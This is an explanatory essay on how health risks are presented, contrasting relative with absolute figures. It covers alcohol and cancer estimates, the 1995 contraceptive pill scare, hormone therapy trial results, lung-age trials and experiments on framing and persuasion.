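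Kari Poikolainen, a public health researcher in Helsinki, agreed and added an objection to the death estimates in Significance's *Misunderstanding the global burden of alcohol*. People report less than they drink, so the team scaled up national intakes to match alcohol sales, but they didn't scale up the intakes in the studies of risk. Suppose that people who report one drink a day really have three, and 3% of them die. The true risk at three drinks is then 3%, but the uncorrected curve would put it at 9%. This could inflate the estimate of 2.8 million deaths, though it wouldn't make a harmless amount of alcohol look harmful.

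Emmanuela Gakidou, the paper's senior author, told the University of Washington that the benefit of one or two drinks a day was "a myth". She and her colleagues wanted governments to reduce drinking across whole populations through measures such as taxes and advertising limits. The absolute figures don't contradict her, because a drink a day had no overall benefit in their model, though it also did almost no overall harm.

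A difference of 4 in 914 is also far too small for this kind of study to measure reliably. The difference depends on the heart benefit, which may be overstated because, as with coffee, some non-drinkers gave up alcohol when they became ill. Without that benefit, the harm from one drink would be larger than 4 per 100,000.

Four years later the same project stopped recommending a single worldwide figure. *Population-level risks of alcohol consumption by amount, geography, age, sex, and year* found a J-shaped risk curve for people aged 40 and over in every region, with the lowest risk between 0.1 and 1.9 drinks a day. For people under 40, the lowest risk was at 0.6 drinks a day or fewer. Older people are more likely to get heart disease, so the apparent heart benefit affects their overall risk more.

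The 2022 press release made a new mistake when it said that young people face higher risks from alcohol than older people. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on global alcohol consumption and population level risks*, Colin Angus of the University of Sheffield objected that the study compared relative risks within each age group. In absolute terms, the project's own figures showed over 14 times as many alcohol deaths in the UK among people aged 70–74 as among those aged 20–24.

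The Surgeon General's January 2025 advisory gave lifetime rather than yearly risks for seven cancers that alcohol can cause. These are risks up to age 80, and they come from a study of 226,162 Australians. A standard US drink contains about 14 g of alcohol.

| Average drinking | Women, any of the seven cancers | Women, breast cancer | Men, any of the seven cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one drink a week | 16.5% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
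| One drink a day | 19.0% | 13.1% | 11.4% |
| Two drinks a day | 21.8% | 15.3% | 13.1% |

One drink a day therefore means one extra cancer for every 40 women and one for every 70 men. About a fifth of alcohol-related cancers are fatal, and each death shortens life by 15 years on average. Adding two years per case for illness, as in the bacon estimate, the average woman loses about seven weeks, or nearly 4 minutes per drink over 50 years.

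This seems a much larger harm than 4 in 100,000. Part of the gap comes from the different time periods, since 4 per 100,000 a year is about 2 per 1,000 over 50 years. Most of the rest is probably because the advisory counts only cancer, while the 2018 team subtracted a benefit to the heart. The advisory's figures are better for judging the cancer risk, but they can't show whether a daily drink shortens life overall.

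### A short period makes almost any risk look small

Spiegelhalter's figure of 25,000 drinkers shows that one drink a day adds little risk over a year. The same kind of figure could make smoking look harmless. The next table uses the death rates for Sam, the imaginary 40-year-old, and assumes that smoking 20 cigarettes a day multiplies them by 2.2.

| Period, starting at age 40 | Extra deaths per 1,000 smokers |
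|---|---|
| One day | 0.005 |
| One year | 2 |
| Ten years | 30 |
| Twenty years | 90 |
| Forty years | 280 |
| Sixty years | 27 |

An advertiser could truthfully claim that smoking for a day adds a 1 in 190,000 chance of dying, although smoking every day takes about eight years off a life. Most of the harm from a day's smoking also comes decades later, so counting only deaths on that day would miss nearly all of it.

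A period can also be too long, as the last row shows. Nearly everyone has died by 100, so the gap between smokers and non-smokers closes again. For deaths, the years of life lost are a better guide. For a disease, the period should be about as long as the habit lasts. Two drinks a day adds only 63 health problems per 100,000 people in a year, but about 3 per 100 over 50 years.

### What else a person should weigh

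A small risk matters more when the harm is severe or can't be undone. One extra case per 1,000 people matters more if the disease is pancreatic cancer than if it is a treatable rash. Some risks fall once the exposure stops. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, reviewers found that people who stop drinking or cut down lower their risk of cancers of the mouth and oesophagus, but the evidence for other cancers is insufficient. Harm to a child in the womb may be permanent, so even a doubtful risk in pregnancy deserves more weight.

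A habit that raises the death rate by 5% shortens life by about six months. Ten such habits, if their effects are independent, multiply the rate by 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, and shorten life by about five years. Someone who dismisses each habit as too small to matter will lose as many years as someone with one large risk. A sensible response is to give up the habits they enjoy least.

Whether a small risk matters depends partly on what a person would have to give up to avoid it. Spiegelhalter and Riesch (2008), in *Bacon sandwiches and middle-class drinkers*, compared a 20-year-old man who drinks four units of alcohol a day with one who drinks one (a British unit is 8 g). The heavier drinker loses about six months of life, or 8 minutes for each extra pint of beer. But he loses those months at the end of his life, and many people care less about the distant future. British health officials reduce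 the value of future benefits by 3.5% for each year of delay. At that rate, the loss is equivalent to about 3 minutes per pint now. (The published figure is 20 seconds, which doesn't match the article's other numbers.) He could reasonably decide that the beer is worth it.

Trying to avoid a risk can also do harm. Rose described a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal side effects occurred in only about 1 in 1,000 people a year. Most healthy people who took it had little to gain, so a tiny risk was enough to outweigh the benefit. Rose concluded that giving healthy people something new, such as a drug, requires good evidence of safety, while removing a harmful exposure requires less.

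People accept much larger risks from exposures they choose. When British experts set drinking limits, one of their tests was that alcohol would cause 1% of deaths if everyone drank at the limit, according to Statsguy's *New alcohol guidelines*. California's warning law for chemicals sets its threshold at one extra cancer per 100,000 people, a thousand times lower. The comparison is rough because one figure counts deaths and the other counts cancer cases. But much of the gap makes sense, because drinkers know they are drinking and get something in return, while people don't choose to have a chemical in their food.

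### The drinker and the regulator

Spiegelhalter and Riesch argue that nobody is right or wrong when officials recommend cutting down and individuals ignore them, because the officials are thinking about society and the individuals about themselves.

However, a large population isn't enough to justify a policy. If a daily glass of wine is worth more to a woman than the 4 minutes she loses by drinking it, 10 million women like her would also be worse off without it, because the total harm and the total pleasure are both 10 million times as large. Rose's argument justifies action when the regulator can do something an individual can't, or has to consider something she doesn't.

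A small individual risk still matters when the exposure can harm other people. Alcohol-related road crashes killed 298,000 people in 2019, and many of them had no say in how much the driver drank. A small risk also matters when a regulator can change what everyone consumes with very little burden on each person. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* reports that Denmark banned industrial trans fats and Finland halved the salt in processed foods. By the end of 2023, 53 countries with 3.7 billion people had trans-fat policies of the kind the World Health Organization recommends. Shoppers would find it much harder to avoid these fats by reading every label.

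Such measures can also reach people whom advice doesn't. A review published twenty years after Rose's paper, also called *Sick individuals and sick populations*, found that individual approaches had given the most deprived communities only limited protection and could widen health inequalities.

A drinker can reasonably ignore a small risk that a regulator has good reason to reduce. Suppose producers made wine 10% weaker and people drank the same number of glasses. A woman who has one drink a day would lower her lifetime risk of cancer by about 0.25 percentage points, or 1 in 400. She may well decide that this isn't worth giving up her favourite wine. Across 10 million such women, the change would prevent about 25,000 cancers, around 5,000 of them fatal. If most drinkers would barely notice the difference, a government has good reason to encourage weaker wine, for example by taxing wine according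 to its strength. She could still buy the stronger wine if she preferred it.

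## How does the choice of figure change what people believe and do?

A campaign for weaker wine could say that switching to it removes a tenth of the extra cancer risk from drinking, or that it prevents cancer in one woman in 400. Both describe the same change, but experiments suggest that the first would persuade more people.

Most of these experiments are about drugs. In 1993 David Malenka and colleagues asked patients about a hypothetical medicine. Farmer and colleagues report that 57% would choose it when they read its benefit as a relative figure, and 15% when they read the same benefit as an absolute one. Doctors respond similarly. In 2011 Thomas Perneger and Thomas Agoritsas described to doctors and patients a new drug that lowered the death rate but had more side effects than existing ones. When they gave the relative reduction, 94% of doctors and 90% of patients agreed that the drug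 was effective. When they gave the absolute reduction of 2 percentage points, 68% of doctors and 67% of patients agreed.

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* pooled 35 such studies in 2011. The studies used different questions and scales, so the reviewers expressed each result as a *standardised mean difference*, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of the answers. The last column below converts this difference into a share of people, assuming the answers follow a bell curve.

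| What the studies measured | Relative minus absolute figure (interval) | Share of the absolute group whom the average person in the relative group outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 51% |
| How large the benefit seemed | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 66% |
| Persuasion | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) | 75% |
| Behaviour | no studies | – |

The choice of figure substantially affects how persuaded people are, but none of the studies checked whether anyone then behaved differently. People found the number needed to treat, which many doctors like, harder to understand than either relative or absolute risk.

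### What people believe after reading a percentage

The Cochrane result for understanding is surprising, since a relative figure leaves out information the reader needs. The BBC experiment shows more directly what happens when readers see only the relative figure. In March 2019, a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment ran in two versions. One reported only that eating more than two portions a week lowered the chance of impairment by 50%. The other gave the fall from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100.

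Farmer and colleagues asked 189 readers of the first version to estimate the two risks, and 97% got them wrong. The typical guess for the higher risk was off by 11 percentage points. Readers of the second version only had to remember the numbers, and their typical error was zero. Comparing guessing with memory is a little unfair, but readers of real stories are in the same position.

The median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, very close to the truth, because people who guessed too high balanced those who guessed too low. That wouldn't necessarily happen with a rare disease, and it is no help to an individual reader anyway. The 1,093 people in the experiment rated both versions as equally interesting, so an editor can't easily defend leaving out the absolute risks on the grounds that they bore people. (They had all reached the end of the story, and four in five had a degree, so they may have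 been more patient than most.)

### The format can matter as much as the reader's values

Beliefs about the size of a risk matter mainly because they affect decisions. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) asked 2,978 people to imagine that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor had offered them statins, which they would have to take daily and which would cost $50 a month. Without the pills, their chance of coronary heart disease over ten years was 6%, and the pills would cut it by 30%, to about 4%.

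Before they saw any figures on the benefit, participants rated how much they would mind heart disease, the cost and the daily pill. The team subtracted the last two ratings from the first to get a score for each person. It then randomly assigned each person to see the benefit presented in one of six ways. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the pills, compared with between 51% and 56% in the five groups that saw some kind of absolute figure.

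| Participant's score | Chose statins after the relative figure | Chose statins after an absolute figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile (minds the cost and the pill more) | 66% | 46% |
| Median | 76% | 55% |
| Upper quartile (minds heart disease more) | 84% | 63% |

Changing the format raised the share of people who chose statins by about 20 percentage points, whatever their values. The share differed by only 17 points between people at the lower and upper quartiles of those values. So the choice of statistic affected the decision at least as much as a large difference in values did. This is more worrying than a wrong answer in a quiz, because there is no correct answer about whether to take a daily pill for a benefit of roughly 2 in 100.

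A newer review of more studies, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusion. It found 17 results on whether a relative figure makes people more inclined to act than a pair of absolute risks or the difference between them. Fourteen showed that it does and three showed no clear effect. Benda and colleagues call this evidence strong, though most of the studies still measured what people intended to do.

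Food may be an exception. In *Absolutely Relative*, a student project in Nottingham, Rice (2010) tested two statements about eating less processed meat on just over 100 people. One gave the benefit as a 17% lower chance of bowel cancer, the other as 8 fewer cases per 1,000 people. When people saw both, 87% thought the relative statement described the larger benefit. But among those who had seen only one, 52% planned to change their diet after the absolute statement and 30% after the relative one. This is weak evidence at best, because the study was small and the difference appeared only when Rice reduced a six-point scale to two categories.

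### "6 in 100 against 7 in 100"

Many specialists in risk communication recommend *frequencies*, such as "6 in 100 people who don't eat bacon daily get bowel cancer, and 7 in 100 who do". This wording includes the baseline and avoids confusion between percent and percentage points. Readers can also see that 93 of the 100 daily bacon eaters never get the disease.

The evidence for frequencies is weaker than their popularity suggests. Cochrane found that people understood frequencies better than percentages, with a standardised difference of 0.69, but those studies were all about diagnostic and screening tests. People in such studies usually have to work out how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease, which is a much harder calculation than comparing 6 with 7.

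Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, rate most of the evidence on how number format affects people's comparisons of two risks as weak or insufficient. One large study by Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz found that people answered questions more accurately from percentages than from frequencies. There is strong evidence, however, that frequencies with a fixed denominator make calculations easier. Comparisons such as "1 in 17 against 1 in 14" are best avoided, because the larger denominator represents the smaller risk.

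A popular way to show frequencies is an *icon array*, a grid of 100 small figures with the affected ones coloured in. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding graphics to numbers helps people calculate a difference. Most studies found that a full grid didn't change how large the difference seemed, which is reassuring if the aim is to be neutral. A picture of only the affected people exaggerates the difference. Seven figures next to six look like a bigger difference than two grids of 100 do, because the 93 and 94 people who stay well are missing.

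Even two absolute formats can leave different impressions. People worried less about a side effect when it was described as 3 extra cases on top of 10 in 100 than when it was described as 13 in 100 compared with 10 in 100. No way of presenting a risk is completely neutral, but these differences are more acceptable than the gap between 57% and 15% in Malenka's study, because the reader can at least check the arithmetic.

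### The pill warning of 1995

In October 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones gestodene or desogestrel, doubled the risk of a blood clot compared with older pills. Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, gives the figures as 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. The relative increase was 100%, and the absolute increase was one extra case per 7,000 women.

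The Independent reported that a study by the Office for National Statistics suggested about one in twenty women on the pill may have stopped taking it because of the warning. The Independent's *Abortions rise by 8 per cent after contraceptive pill scare* gives the official number of abortions in England and Wales in 1996 as 177,225, up by more than 13,500 on the year before and the first rise in five years. Family planning experts thought poor services had made the effects of the warning worse, so the warning may not explain the whole increase.

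The abortions far outnumbered the clots that the warning could have prevented. Roughly 1.5 million women were taking the newer pills, so one extra case per 7,000 comes to a little over 200 clots a year, most of them not fatal. The committee advised women to switch to an older pill, not to give up contraception, and following that advice could have prevented most of these clots with almost no downside. The women who simply stopped risked pregnancy, which causes more clots than either kind of pill.

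Gigerenzer argues that there would have been no such panic if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase. This is plausible, but according to The Independent's *The risks of telling all*, the committee did announce an absolute rate, of 1.5 cases per 10,000 women a year on the newer pills. (That is closer to the rate for the older pills, 1 in 7,000 or about 1.4 per 10,000, so someone may have mixed them up.) Announcing an absolute figure doesn't help much if people only hear about the doubling. In The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, the Chief Medical Officer of the time defended the warning, writing that the overriding concern had been women's safety.

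Pill scares tend to lead to more pregnancies. The Office for National Statistics notes that conceptions rose after scares in 1976 to 1977, 1983 and 1986. A Dutch scare in 1977 led to 22% more abortions, and contraceptive use in the Netherlands took five years to recover.

The 1 in 7,000 figure also turned out to be too low. The European Medicines Agency's *Combined hormonal contraceptives* gives the yearly number of clots per 10,000 women as about 2 without the pill, 5 to 7 on the older pills and 9 to 12 on those with gestodene or desogestrel. The ratio between the two kinds of pill is still nearly 2, but the rate on the older pills is about four times the 1995 figure. The extra risk is 4 or 5 per 10,000 women a year, or about 1 in 2,200. That is still small, but someone who relied on the reassuring 1995 figure would have underestimated it by a factor of three.

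### Hormone therapy after 2002

In a trial of hormone therapy, the American Women's Health Initiative gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. Researchers stopped the trial in July 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the pill seemed to be doing more harm than good. The best-known result was a 26% rise in breast cancer.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio | Cases per 10,000 women a year, placebo | Cases per 10,000 women a year, hormones | Difference |
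|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.26 | 30 | 38 | 8 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 21 | 29 | 8 more |
| Clot in the lung | 2.13 | 8 | 16 | 8 more |
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 | 30 | 37 | 7 more |
| Bowel cancer | 0.63 | 16 | 10 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 15 | 10 | 5 fewer |

Increases of 26%, 41% and 113% each correspond to eight extra cases here. For breast cancer, that is about 4 extra cases per 1,000 women over five years. The confidence interval for the breast cancer ratio ran from 1.00 to 1.59.

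The paper's summary gave the absolute differences, but prescriptions still fell sharply. Adam Hersh and colleagues found that prescriptions for the pill in the trial were 66% lower in the first half of 2003 than a year earlier. Prescriptions for the main oestrogen-only pill fell by 33%, although this trial hadn't tested it. When the results for oestrogen alone came out in 2004, the women taking it had slightly fewer breast cancers than those on placebo (26 against 33 per 10,000 a year), a difference that could have been due to chance.

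Percentages don't explain all of this. Doctors had been prescribing hormones partly to protect the heart, and a trial that found more heart disease was a good reason to stop prescribing them for that purpose. But the women in the trial were 63 on average, while most women who want treatment for hot flushes are about ten years younger. In 2013 JoAnn Manson and colleagues published the balance of serious harms and benefits by age. With the combined pill, there were 12 extra events per 10,000 women a year at ages 50 to 59 and 38 at ages 70 to 79. With oestrogen alone, there were 19 fewer events in the younger group and 51 more in the older one. A 52-year-old could not have worked out the balance for her own age from a single percentage.

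In November 2025 the FDA said it would have the most prominent warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia removed from hormone therapy labels. It kept the warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. The health department said that women who start treatment within ten years of menopause may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50%, of Alzheimer's disease by 35% and of fractures by 50% to 60%.

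These are again relative figures, this time favouring the drug. At the trial's baseline rate of hip fracture, a 50% cut means 7 or 8 fewer cases per 10,000 women a year, about the same size as the increase in breast cancer that alarmed people in 2002. The claims about the heart and Alzheimer's disease also rely heavily on cohort studies, which are open to the confounding described for foods. The older warnings were probably too broad, since they applied even to low-dose vaginal creams. But an announcement correcting one misleading impression could easily have included the baseline rates.

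### Who reports absolute risks?

Journal articles often make the baseline hard to find. In 2006 Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues examined 222 articles that reported a ratio, such as a relative risk, in six leading medical journals. In 68% of them, the summary didn't give the absolute risks behind the first ratio. Summaries gave these risks for 62% of randomised trials but 21% of cohort studies, which are often used to study food.

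Press releases and news stories often have the same problem. Farmer and colleagues cite a 2002 analysis of medical journals' press releases, which found that only 55% of those comparing two groups included the baseline. In 2000, Ray Moynihan and colleagues looked at 207 American news stories about three drugs. Of the 124 that put a number on the benefit, 83% gave only a relative figure.

More recent audits suggest that rules can increase the reporting of absolute effects. *Exploring the characteristics, methods and reporting of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* examined 100 reviews that pooled hazard ratios. Cochrane expects its reviewers to include a table of absolute effects, and 80% of the Cochrane reviews in the sample gave an absolute figure, compared with 8% of the others. However, only 22 of the 100 reviews calculated and reported the absolute effects correctly.

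The main reporting guidelines now mention absolute risks. CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials, has recommended since 2010 that researchers report both relative and absolute effects for yes-or-no outcomes, and the 2025 edition still does. STROBE, the checklist for cohort and case-control studies, only recommends that researchers consider translating a relative risk into an absolute one for a meaningful period. Britain's Science Media Centre asks journalists to include the absolute risk whenever the paper or press release contains it. Most headlines about food are based on cohort and case-control studies, where the guidance is weakest, and journalists can't pass on a figure that the researchers left out.

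### Do people change when they learn their lung age?

Absolute risks can be too small to motivate anyone, so some doctors use ages instead. *Lung age* is effective age judged by lung function alone. For example, a 50-year-old smoker might have a lung age of 65.

In a trial published in 2008, Gary Parkes, an English family doctor, and colleagues tested whether the choice of figure affected quitting among 561 smokers. All of them had a lung function test and advice to quit. Half learned their lung age, and the rest got the raw measurement in a letter. A year later, 14% of the first group and 6% of the second had stopped smoking, as Spiegelhalter notes. That is a large gain, about one extra quitter for every 14 people told their lung age. The trial is one of the few experiments to measure behaviour.

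It isn't clear why telling smokers their lung age worked. If the shock of a high lung age made people quit, those with the worst results should have quit most often, but they were no more likely to stop than smokers with normal lungs. Perhaps the conversation mattered more than the number. Spiegelhalter also cites a study of 144 smokers that cast doubt on whether lung age increases motivation, and a suggestion that it could reduce motivation in smokers whose lung age is normal. The smaller study can't overturn the larger one, but the larger study's result needs repeating before anyone relies on the 14%.

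The evidence on *heart age*, which applies the same idea to the risk of heart attack and stroke, is also mixed. One trial assigned more than 3,000 people to ordinary medical advice, a risk score or their heart age. A year later, measures of metabolic health had improved in both groups given a risk figure, and more in the heart-age group. Yet Benda and colleagues describe a study in which heart age and a pair of percentages had the same effect on people's intentions. In two others, an "effective age" made people less inclined to act than a relative risk reduction did. Ages are vivid and reasonably accurate, but they don't reliably persuade people better than other formats.

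### To inform or to persuade?

Someone who wants people to eat less bacon or take their statins has a reason to use the relative figure. The usual defence is that the advice is good, so a figure that persuades more people to follow it does more good. Farmer and colleagues accept that using the relative figure may sometimes be appropriate when a rare but severe harm is very easy to avoid, for example by wearing a seatbelt. Changing to an older pill in 1995 would have been another example.

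That defence is much weaker when the right choice depends on the person. In the statin experiment, showing the relative figure raised the share choosing treatment by about 20 percentage points, even among people who cared most about avoiding pills and costs. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* criticises presenting benefits this way because it makes small effects look large. It gives the example of breast screening, where a 25% reduction in breast cancer deaths means one fewer death per 1,000 women. Lower uptake isn't a failure if the people who decline have understood what they were offered. *Medicines and society* (2025) adds that patients are often less likely to accept preventive drugs when they see the absolute benefit, and regards this as helpful in reducing overprescribing.

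People who publish an alarming figure also have little control over how others respond to it. In 1995 the committee wanted women to change pills, but many stopped taking the pill altogether. Alarming figures can reduce trust too. In 2007 the World Cancer Research Fund publicised its finding that 50 g of processed meat a day raised bowel cancer risk by 21%, and the coverage turned into an argument about whether the charity had misled people. The Fund later changed how it presented the figures.

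Informing people may also conflict less with persuading them than it seems, because nearly all the evidence that relative figures persuade better comes from what people say they would do in an imaginary choice. An organisation that wants to change behaviour can give both absolute risks, say what it recommends and why, and make the recommended choice easier. Readers who disagree can then see which part they disagree with.
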